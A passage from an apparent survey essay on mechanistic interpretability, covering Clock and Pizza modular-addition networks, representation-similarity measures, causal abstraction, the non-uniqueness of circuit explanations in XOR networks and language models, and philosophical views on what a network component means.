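| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0 and 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 5 and 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
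| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Clock and Pizza networks give the same final answers but different raw scores, so they are not functionally equivalent, and an observer who sees the scores can tell them apart without looking inside. One of Zhong and colleagues' tests measures how much the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two input numbers. A value near 0 means that the score depends mostly on that distance, and a value near 1 means that it hardly depends on it. Their example Pizza network had a value of 0.17, and their Clock network had a value of 0.85.

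A second test requires access to the vectors that represent the two numbers inside the network. It measures how similarly small changes to the two vectors affect a score. The similarity was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network, as one would expect if the Pizza network adds the vectors and the Clock network multiplies their coordinates.

Which algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. The Pizza network had fixed attention that gave both numbers equal weight, while the Clock network learned its attention. When the researchers moved gradually from fixed to learned attention, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a point that depended on their width. Some networks seemed to be hybrids that used different circles in different ways. Many fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clear circles, and others arranged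 them along lines or more complicated curves.

### Two algorithms or one?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the Clock and Pizza networks do the same thing when one looks at groups of neurons. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, grouped first-layer neurons that use the same circle. Before the ReLU, such a neuron computes approximately

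cos(A + φ) + cos(B + ψ),

where A and B are the angles of the two numbers and φ and ψ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal, the sum becomes

(cos A + cos B) cos φ − (sin A + sin B) sin φ.

Every neuron in the group then depends on the same two quantities, cos A + cos B and sin A + sin B, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. Plotting them for all pairs of numbers fills a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the shifts are unrelated, the group depends on cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B separately, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

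Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In a group of neurons from each network, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and both plots showed the disc. A third type of network, which received the two vectors side by side instead of added together, produced a torus. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, the researchers concluded that the Clock representation is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

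That conclusion is stronger than their measurements support. Networks with fixed and learned attention still differed considerably on Zhong and colleagues' second test. The statistical distance between their results was 0.78, compared with 1.35 between the fixed-attention networks and those that produce a torus. A few neurons in the learned-attention networks also contained a term that depends directly on A + B, as the Clock algorithm requires. The disc may describe most of what these neurons do, but not everything that learned attention adds.

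The paper also proposes that all these networks share one universal structure, because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. But a projection can lose information, so this relationship is looser than the invertible linear maps that connect the final vectors of equivalent language models. With modulus 12, for example, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are different points on the torus, but both map to the centre of the disc.

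### Voting on the answer

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the common algorithm more abstractly. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows one modular addition to be split into several smaller ones. To find 5 + 4 modulo 6, for example, it is enough to know that the sum is odd and divisible by 3, because 3 is the only number from 0 to 5 that is both.

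A network can combine these clues by voting. For example, one group of neurons might give candidate answers scores that repeat every two numbers, and another might give scores that repeat every three. Each score is the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the right answer on that group's circle.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that repeats every 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
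| Score that repeats every 3 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Neither group determines the answer alone, but 3 gets the highest total. Numbers that a group does not distinguish, such as 0 and 3 in the second group, form what mathematicians call a coset.

This exact method does not work for modulus 59 because 59 is prime. Instead, the networks arrange the numbers on circles in different orders, and each group gives similar scores to numbers that are close together on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call a set of such neighbours an approximate coset.

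With modulus 7, for example, one circle could have the numbers in their usual order, so that 0 lies between 6 and 1. Another could go up in steps of 2, so that 0 lies between 5 and 2. On either circle alone, the right answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.62. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer 2 and the best wrong answer only 0.40, because numbers next to the right answer on one circle are further from it on the other. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed to clearly separate right from wrong answers grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their trained networks followed the same pattern.

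On this view, Clock and Pizza are two ways of producing the votes. The researchers compare them to two programs that search a graph by the same method but store the data differently. The description fits so many networks partly because it is very general. McCracken and colleagues point out in their proof that any neuron whose response is a sine wave qualifies.

Some of the evidence is not built into the definition. In many networks, replacing the neurons' values with fitted sine waves still gave every answer correctly, although the deeper layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. When the modulus was 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, the networks tended to use circles on which some numbers coincide exactly, as the Chinese remainder theorem would suggest.

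Whether Clock and Pizza count as one algorithm or two depends on what one compares.

| What is compared | Result for Clock and Pizza networks |
|---|---|
| Final answers | The same |
| Raw scores | Pizza's depend more on the distance between the two numbers |
| Effects of small changes to the two input vectors | Nearly equal in Pizza, often different in Clock |
| Groups of first-layer neurons | Nearly the same disc |
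| Overall strategy | The same voting scheme |

These results are compatible, because Zhong and colleagues found a difference in how the networks compute their scores, while the later papers found structure that the networks share. The dispute is largely about which level of description should define an algorithm. The results do not show that equal behaviour produces equal internals, because the networks' raw scores differed.

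### Models trained on similar data

Some researchers expect similarities even between models that do different tasks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we perceive is a shadow of a deeper reality. On this view, photographs and captions are shadows of the same world, so image models and language models should come to represent it in similar ways.

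Such convergence would mean that learning from data about the same world restricts which internals are likely to arise. Networks with the same behaviour could then have similar internals in practice, even where no theorem guarantees it. The convergence would not mean that behaviour determines internals, since an image model and a language model have different kinds of input and output.

Testing the hypothesis requires a measure of how similar two models' activations are on matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions. Every such measure ignores some differences between the activations.

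| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron matching | Each neuron with its best partner in the other model | The order of the neurons |
| Canonical correlation | The activations after the best linear maps | Any invertible linear map, and so lengths and angles |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | How similar each model finds each pair of inputs | Rotations, shifts and overall scale |
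| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Which inputs each model places closest together | The arrangement of everything further away |
| Betti numbers | The number of separate pieces, loops and cavities | All distances, and which input is where |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used Betti numbers to tell discs from circles and tori. A disc has no loop around a hole, a circle has one, and a torus has two. Swapping the positions of any two inputs would not change the Betti numbers.

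Two measures can give completely different results for the same pair of models. Suppose each model represents an input as a single number, and the inputs are two apples, two pears and two hammers.

| | Apples | Pears | Hammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 and 1 | 10 and 11 | 50 and 51 |
| Second model | 0 and 1 | 50 and 51 | 10 and 11 |

In both models, the nearest neighbour of each object is the other object of its kind, so the nearest-neighbour overlap is 100%. But apples are closer to pears in the first model and closer to hammers in the second, and the CKA is only 0.02.

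Some measures also give high scores to representations that have nothing in common. If two models assign independent random vectors of length d to n inputs, the expected CKA in its usual linear form is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.09 for vectors of length 100 and 0.8 for vectors of length 4,000. Comparing small and large models on the same inputs could therefore show apparent convergence just because the larger models have longer vectors. Nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated models share on average about 1% of each input's ten nearest neighbours, whatever the length of the vectors.

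Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for such effects by calculating what each score would be if the two models' inputs were matched at random. The correction greatly weakened the evidence for global convergence, but the agreement between local neighbourhoods remained. In the example with fruit and hammers, the models would agree on which objects belong together but not on how the groups are arranged.

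A paper from September 2026 likewise separates shared structure from shared geometry. The distinction matters for language models because the linear map between the final vectors of two equivalent models need not preserve distances. Two models can therefore behave identically and still score low on a measure that compares distances.

Another test compares trained models with models that have only their random initial weights. In a paper from May 2026, the similarity between untrained models was 0.864, higher than the 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained models can be similar because they receive the same inputs, and a random network can preserve much of the inputs' structure. For example, two untrained image models might both place dark photographs near each other. Random matching would not correct for this, because it also destroys the similarities that come from the inputs. A high score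 is therefore evidence that training made two models alike only if it exceeds the score of the same models before training.

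## Does looking inside a network single out one explanation of it?

Someone with a network's weights can observe and change every activation, so they can measure any causal effect inside the network. But an explanation leaves out most of this detail and describes the network as carrying out a short algorithm. More than one algorithm can fit the same weights, and the number depends on the rules for matching parts of a network to steps of an algorithm. Under the loosest rules, every algorithm for a task fits almost every network that performs the task.

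### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a part of a network that can produce the behaviour in question without the rest. Take a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1. It has four hidden neurons, with outputs p, q, r and s. The network's output is p + q + r − 2s, and any value above 0.5 counts as 1.

| a, b | p = max(0, a − b) | q = max(0, b − a) | r = max(0, a + b) | s = max(0, a + b − 1) | p + q | r − 2s |
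|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show that p and q give the right answers without r and s, and vice versa. Six of the 15 possible groups of these neurons are circuits that make no errors. The two pairs suggest different algorithms. Neuron p detects when only a is 1 and q when only b is 1, while r detects when at least one input is 1 and s when both are.

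To read an algorithm off a circuit, a researcher has to decide which activations stand for which values. For example, r can be 0, 1 or 2, and the researcher could count both 1 and 2 as "at least one". A reading is consistent if running the network and then translating its activations gives the same values as translating first and then running the algorithm.

Causal abstraction also requires the network and the algorithm to respond alike to interventions. Suppose the network contains only r and s. On the input (1, 1), it outputs 0. If s instead takes the value it has on the input (0, 1), the output rises to 2, which counts as 1. The algorithm "at least one, but not both" also gives 1 when "both" becomes false and "at least one" stays true. The network and the algorithm agree on every such swap, because r − 2s exceeds 0.5 exactly when r is at least 1 and s is 0. The interchange-intervention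 accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which they agree, is therefore 100%.

The same reading fails in the full network. On the input (1, 0), setting r to 0 should change the answer to 0, but p keeps the output at 1. Intervening on the whole network can therefore reveal a backup that testing r and s in isolation would miss.

### Thousands of explanations for XOR

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR from slightly noisy inputs, then tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit. This gives more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

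They also searched in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

Wider networks had far more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

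When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of width three to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose to four, then stopped changing significantly. This suggests that some of the extra explanations come from spare capacity. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones also had many explanations. Its last layers, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if its earlier layers contain at least one.

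These counts overstate how much the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network can run two algorithms side by side, as the four-neuron network does, and then a complete explanation has to mention both. A network could also compute a value in one layer and pass it to the next, and then locating the value in either layer would be correct.

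The circuit readings also did not have to pass interchange interventions, which can rule some readings out. For instance, neuron r could stand for "both" if only an activation of 2 counts as true. But in the network that contains only r and s, raising r from 0 to 1 can change the answer, while raising it from 1 to 2 never does, which favours reading r as "at least one". The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they did pass these interventions.

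### Fitting any algorithm to any network

A variable in an algorithm need not correspond to particular neurons. Researchers can re-encode a layer's activations with an invertible function, called an alignment map, change one of the new coordinates, and convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and others published in 2024, uses gradient descent to find an alignment map, restricted to rotations, that gives a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) asks what happens if the map can be any invertible function.

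They proved that some map gives an IIA of 100% for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- One could list all possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for each variable in the algorithm to have its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
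- The network solves the task, and so does the algorithm.

In the proof, each coordinate alone is enough to identify the whole input. In the XOR task, for example, we could number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4, and choose a map that re-encodes the hidden activations for 01 as (2, 2) and those for 10 as (3, 3). The first coordinate can then stand for "at least one" without the second, because the input's number determines whether at least one of its digits is 1.

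Suppose the network runs on 01 but with the first coordinate taken from 00. The result is (1, 2), a pair that never occurs in normal use, so the map can convert it into any activations not already assigned to another pair. The algorithm outputs 0 when "at least one" is false, so we map the pair to activations for which the network also outputs 0. The same method works for every other mixed pair. It also works for infinitely many inputs, because a list of inputs and their mixtures uses only a negligible part of the available activations.

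The map effectively stores the algorithm's answer under every intervention, and the network only turns activations into outputs. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) obtained with such a map is therefore no evidence that the network computes the algorithm's intermediate steps.

The experiments also included networks that cannot do the task, which the theorem does not cover. In one task, a text introduces Juana and Kristi and later says "Kristi gave it to", which the language model should complete with "Juana". The candidate algorithm first works out whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced, then picks the other person. Sutter and colleagues tried to align it with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task. But flexible maps, which were themselves invertible neural networks, reached an IIA of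 100% on models of every size before training, when their weights were random.

Linear maps gave more sensible results. For the largest model, their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only after training. In a second task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. Linear maps gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the relevant information was easiest to manipulate. This difference disappeared with flexible maps.

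Some maps that should exist were hard to find. One algorithm for the second task stores the first input, then computes the answer. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the flexible maps had too little capacity.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that a test allowing only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in some other way, while a test allowing every map cannot fail. No accepted principle determines which maps to allow between these extremes.

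### Rocks, programs and good explanations

Philosophers have faced a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that a physical system implements almost any computation if any mapping between their states is allowed. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If we match these to the successive states of a computer program, the rock counts as running that program by this standard.

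David Chalmers, among others, replied that the labels must give the right results even for inputs the system never received, and that separate parts of the program's state must correspond to separate parts of the system. These requirements exclude the rock, but Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that the theorem by Sutter and colleagues amounts to an even stronger argument of the same kind, because its mappings meet causal requirements too.

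They accept the conclusion for implementation but not for explanation. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if one can re-encode the system's variables, group some of them and ignore the rest, so that the result responds to interventions as the algorithm does. Whether a system implements an algorithm always depends on which re-encodings are permitted.

They illustrate this with two devices that receive two shapes and two faces, and report whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. The direct device checks whether the shapes match and whether the faces match, then compares the two results. The indirect device also checks whether the shapes match, but it works out its final answer separately, using all four inputs. It never uses the result of the shape check, and no part of it records whether the faces match.

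One can still recover that information, because the faces match exactly when the indirect device's result for the shapes agrees with its final answer. Suppose that the shapes match and the faces don't, so the answer is "no". In the direct device, changing the result for the shapes to "no" changes the answer to "yes". To imitate this in the indirect device, one has to simultaneously set the result for the shapes to "no" and the final answer to "yes". With this more complicated intervention, the indirect device implements the direct device's algorithm.

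Geiger and colleagues are willing to call this implementation because the mapping shows how to control the device in the algorithm's terms. But they think it is a poor explanation if one also wants to predict what the system will do in new situations. Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the same procedure should work for shapes and arrows. A mapping tailored to the old examples gives no reason to expect this.

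The maps in Sutter and colleagues' language task failed this kind of test. IIA was low when the test texts contained names that were not in the texts used to fit the map. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

Their account also connects the choice of explanation to meaning. They hold that a component represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses this information, and the component can misrepresent the property. Suppose a network follows the direct algorithm except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same. A more complicated algorithm that includes this exception fits perfectly, but by that algorithm the network makes no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the faces, one has to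 prefer the simpler, direct algorithm even though it fits less well.

### Would linear maps be enough?

Allowing only linear maps blocks the theorem's construction, and there are some independent reasons for this restriction. Later layers can easily read information that earlier ones store linearly. In the pair-comparison task, Geiger and others had found no match between an algorithm's variables and groups of neurons in a trained network, but rotating the activations revealed one. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols non-linearly, but Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model shown to store a causal variable that way.

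Linear maps also suit a language model's last layer, because the final vectors of two equivalent models generally differ by an invertible linear map. If researchers allow all such maps, any algorithm that aligns with one model's final vectors also aligns with the other's. This isn't guaranteed if they match algorithms to individual coordinates.

Banning non-linear maps does not make explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues matched variables to whole neurons, without allowing even a rotation, and still found 159 perfect mappings. Choosing the smallest explanation did not single one out either, and they question whether one extra neuron is reason enough to reject a completely different algorithm.

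Linear interventions can also mislead. Aleksandar Makelov and others warned in 2023 that these interventions may activate "dormant pathways", parts of a network that have no influence in normal use. Suppose that activation c is 1 when a text mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, but has no effect on the output. Activation d would affect the output, but it is 0 for every text. A researcher who intervenes on an equal mixture of c and d can copy its value from a text with c = 1 to a text with c = 0. This changes the second text's activations (c, d) from (0, 0) to (½, ½). The output changes because d is no longer 0, so the mixture appears to tell the output whether a text mentions a woman, even though it has no such effect on ordinary texts.

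Zhengxuan Wu and others replied in 2024 that an explanation of this kind can still predict and control what a model does. They also argued that the apparent illusion may come from how Makelov's team evaluated the explanations, and that it depends on what one means by a cause. (Geiger was a co-author of both papers.) In the example, everyone can agree about the activations. Pushing them along the mixture changes the output, but the model doesn't rely on the mixture when it processes ordinary texts.

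Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that explanations only need to be useful for prediction or control, so it does not matter if several succeed. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The pragmatic view works well if the rival explanations agree on every case of interest. If they agree only on the interventions already tried, a safety auditor who wants to know how a model will behave after further training still has to choose between them.

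### Circuits in language models

Exhaustive searches are impossible in language models, but researchers have compared circuits found in different ways. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models always had to copy a word. After a sequence such as A B C D, some other words and then A B C again, the model should predict D. Only the frequency of the words varied, from rare to common. The search removed a connection between components if removing it changed the output probabilities by less than a set amount.

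Circuits for words of different frequencies contained different connections, and those for rarer words were larger. These differences may not mean that a model processes rare and common words differently, because connections found for only one frequency range also improved performance on the others. Except in the smallest model, connections shared by most ranges were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between texts with rare and common words also gave no evidence of separate mechanisms.

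Even repeated searches with words of similar frequency found different circuits, so Makou and colleagues think the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. Similarly, in the XOR network, r and s form a circuit on their own, and adding p, q or both still gives a circuit. Listing the neurons would make these look like four different circuits, although all four contain r and s.

Some ways of testing a circuit hide this multiplicity. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those that the search rejected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between them. To check their own tests, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests correctly detected two mechanisms in these transformers, but they could still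 have missed small differences in the Pythia models or differences inside individual components.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied individual neurons. When asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a language model should answer "Scar". When Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from a question about who the main character is, the answer became "Simba", the intermediate name needed to reach "Scar". Similar replacements in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 11 such questions each, made 26 of 32 answers start with the intermediate name. Replacing random neurons never changed the preferred answer.

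Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. For the *Lion King* question, between four and eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two sets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for a slight preference after seeing some of the results. Many different interventions will change a slight preference, so the existence of alternative sets partly reflects how close the model was to changing its answer.

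Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a group of neurons can seem to carry information that it doesn't. In a smaller model, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect, because these activations were nearly the same for every question. The preference depended on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital.

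### The effect of analysts' choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would find the same circuit in the same model. The question has legal relevance because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. The analysis varied seven methodological choices, including how to disable a connection and how to score a circuit, using published options for each. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed procedure then turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

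Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common (28%) attributed it mainly to late layers. Standardising the scoring method reduced disagreement to 59%. Omitting circuit size from the statement and comparing only circuits of equal size reduced it to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits.

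The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Makou and colleagues' results suggest that such circuits might still do the same thing. Mahale disputes this for GPT-2, because the circuits' behaviour agreed hardly more often than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The two studies may be less contradictory than they seem. Makou and colleagues used one search method and chose its settings to keep the circuits' behaviour close to the full model's. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections. More than half came from a scoring method that rejected almost nothing, while another rejected 78% of the candidates. Some of these circuits may therefore be poor explanations rather than equally good rivals, but analysts have no agreed way to tell them apart.

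Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. An experiment that changes an activation and observes the output can support a claim about a circuit only if certain assumptions hold, such as that the circuit includes all the relevant pathways and that the intervention activates no dormant ones. They add that a high validation score does not establish these assumptions.

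None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions, and eight relied at least partly on a performance score instead. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the figures do not show how common the practice is. A larger check of 30 papers used only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence about what the papers contain. Still, the proposal would make disagreements like the one over dormant pathways easier to locate, because each side would have to state what it assumes about ordinary inputs.

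### Comparing explanations without writing them down

Two models might share an explanation even if nobody can say what it is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition needs limits on what counts as implementing, because with unrestricted alignment maps almost all algorithms for a task would be equivalent. Sun and Toneva avoid this by comparing how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's.

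The test creates a variant of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation intact. It then checks whether each model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or of the other model. If the two models share an explanation, both results should be equally likely, and the score is close to 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

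Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that count duplicates, and built 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm. The test can therefore detect degrees of similarity that a count of explanations would miss.

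For language models on the task with the two names, average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The method requires someone to find a circuit before making the variants, so choosing a different circuit could change the result.

### When an abstraction is provably unique

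Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, derive conditions under which a network's connections determine its higher-level variables. They assume that neurons influence one another only through a small number of intermediate variables. This assumption alone does not determine what those variables are. For example, if neuron x<sub>1</sub> affects y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub>, while x<sub>2</sub> affects only y<sub>2</sub>, two intermediate variables can account for these effects in three ways.

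| | One variable | The other variable |
|---|---|---|
| First way | x<sub>1</sub> affects y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>2</sub> affects y<sub>2</sub> |
| Second way | x<sub>1</sub> affects y<sub>1</sub> | x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> affect y<sub>2</sub> |
| Third way | x<sub>1</sub> affects y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> affect y<sub>2</sub> |

Saulus and colleagues therefore add an "anchor" condition. Each intermediate variable must have at least one neuron that influences only that variable and at least one that depends only on that variable. None of the three ways meets this condition.

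In a slightly larger example, x<sub>1</sub> affects y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub> affects y<sub>2</sub> and y<sub>3</sub>, and x<sub>2</sub> affects y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> and y<sub>3</sub>. Only one pair of variables can account for these effects. One variable carries the influence of x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> to y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub>, and the other carries the influence of x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> to y<sub>2</sub> and y<sub>3</sub>. The anchors are x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>, y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>3</sub>. Under further assumptions, Saulus and colleagues show that the algorithm relating such variables is also unique, apart from simple changes in how one expresses their values.

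Simulations with known variables confirmed the theory, but for a network trained on arithmetic, the only check was whether the result looked sensible. It is unclear how often trained networks meet the theory's conditions. In an ordinary fully connected layer, every neuron affects every neuron in the next layer, so a single intermediate variable could account for all the connections. The pattern of connections becomes informative only if one treats the weakest ones as absent, and the explanation could then depend on the cutoff.

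## Is there more to a component's meaning than its effect on the output?

Most philosophical theories of content imply that a component's meaning involves more than its effect on the output, because they make meaning depend on facts that behaviour may not determine, such as how later layers use an activation or what examples the network learned from. They therefore conflict with claim (c) of the invariance thesis, that whatever an observer cannot estimate from behaviour is no part of the network's meaning. But claim (c) is correct in many cases, and it is hard to say which differences between functionally equivalent networks matter to meaning.

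Philosophers distinguish a vehicle, which carries a meaning, from its content, which is the meaning itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. A neuron that responds to dogs is a vehicle, and its content might be "dog". Different vehicles can have the same content, as "dog" and "DOG" do, so two different activations can have the same meaning.

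### Differences of notation

The best argument for claim (c) is a comparison with physics. Only differences in voltage have physical effects, so raising the electric potential by 100 volts everywhere would change nothing measurable. Physicists treat the absolute value as part of the notation, and call the freedom to choose it a gauge symmetry. Flyxion describes weights the same way, and the one-neuron networks fit this description well. Hardly anyone would say that a neuron's meaning changes when its activation shrinks and a larger outgoing weight compensates.

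Michael Dummett defended a similar view about language in 1976. He argued that if a Martian or a robot used a human language just as people do, we could credit it with knowing what the words mean, however different its internal mechanisms were.

The comparison with physics fails in one respect, because an intervention can distinguish the two one-neuron networks, while no measurement of any kind reveals the absolute potential. The networks seem identical only to an observer who may not look inside. If that made their difference a matter of notation, then the difference between a clockwork watch and a battery-powered one would also be a matter of notation for anyone who sees only the dial. Flyxion also acknowledges that a fibre can be larger than the set of weight settings that the architecture's symmetries connect. Even if those symmetries only change the notation, it takes a separate argument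 to show that the same is true of the other differences within the fibre.

Another difference is that Dummett was discussing words that a speaker uses in public, where other people can observe how the speaker uses them, while a hidden neuron has no public use.

### Interchangeable pieces of a program

The invariance thesis gives a meaning to a whole network but not to its parts. Observational equivalence, a concept from computer science, covers both. Two program fragments are observationally equivalent if replacing one with the other never changes the observable result of any complete program. A fragment's meaning is what it contributes to every program that could contain it. For example, x + x and 2x are equivalent if x is a number. But if f() is a counter that returns 1 on its first call and 2 on its second, f() + f() gives 3 while 2·f() gives 2, so these fragments are not equivalent.

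Observational equivalence must hold in every program, not just one. A shop's software might contain an instruction for negative prices that never runs. Replacing it would not change what that software does, but it could change another program that uses the same instruction. Checking for observational equivalence therefore means putting a fragment into other programs, which is more like intervening than like watching one finished program. Despite its name, observational equivalence gives little support to claim (c).

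The definition is stricter than common sense when applied directly to neurons. The neurons max(0, 3x − 1) and max(0, x − 1/3) are not interchangeable, because with an outgoing weight of 2 and x = 1 they produce outputs of 4 and 4/3. They become interchangeable only if each neuron's outgoing weight is swapped along with it. Programmers do something similar with abstract data types. One module might store a temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, while the rest of the program can set or read it only through functions that convert the units. The two modules are observationally equivalent, even though a programmer who inspects the memory will find 20 in one and 68 in the other.

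Whether two programs are equivalent also depends on what the surrounding program can observe. Bubble sort and merge sort, two standard sorting methods, return the same list. For 1,000 items, bubble sort may need 499,500 comparisons and merge sort fewer than 9,000, so a surrounding program that measures running time can distinguish them. If it can't measure time, the two are equivalent, but merge sort still produces two sorted halves before the final list and bubble sort does not. Their equivalence does not determine what their intermediate steps represent.

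### A machine with every answer written down

The best-known argument against judging a mind by its behaviour is in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only finitely many different things in an hour, so a huge team could in principle list every conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time the person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line.

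The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they don't show that he plays well.

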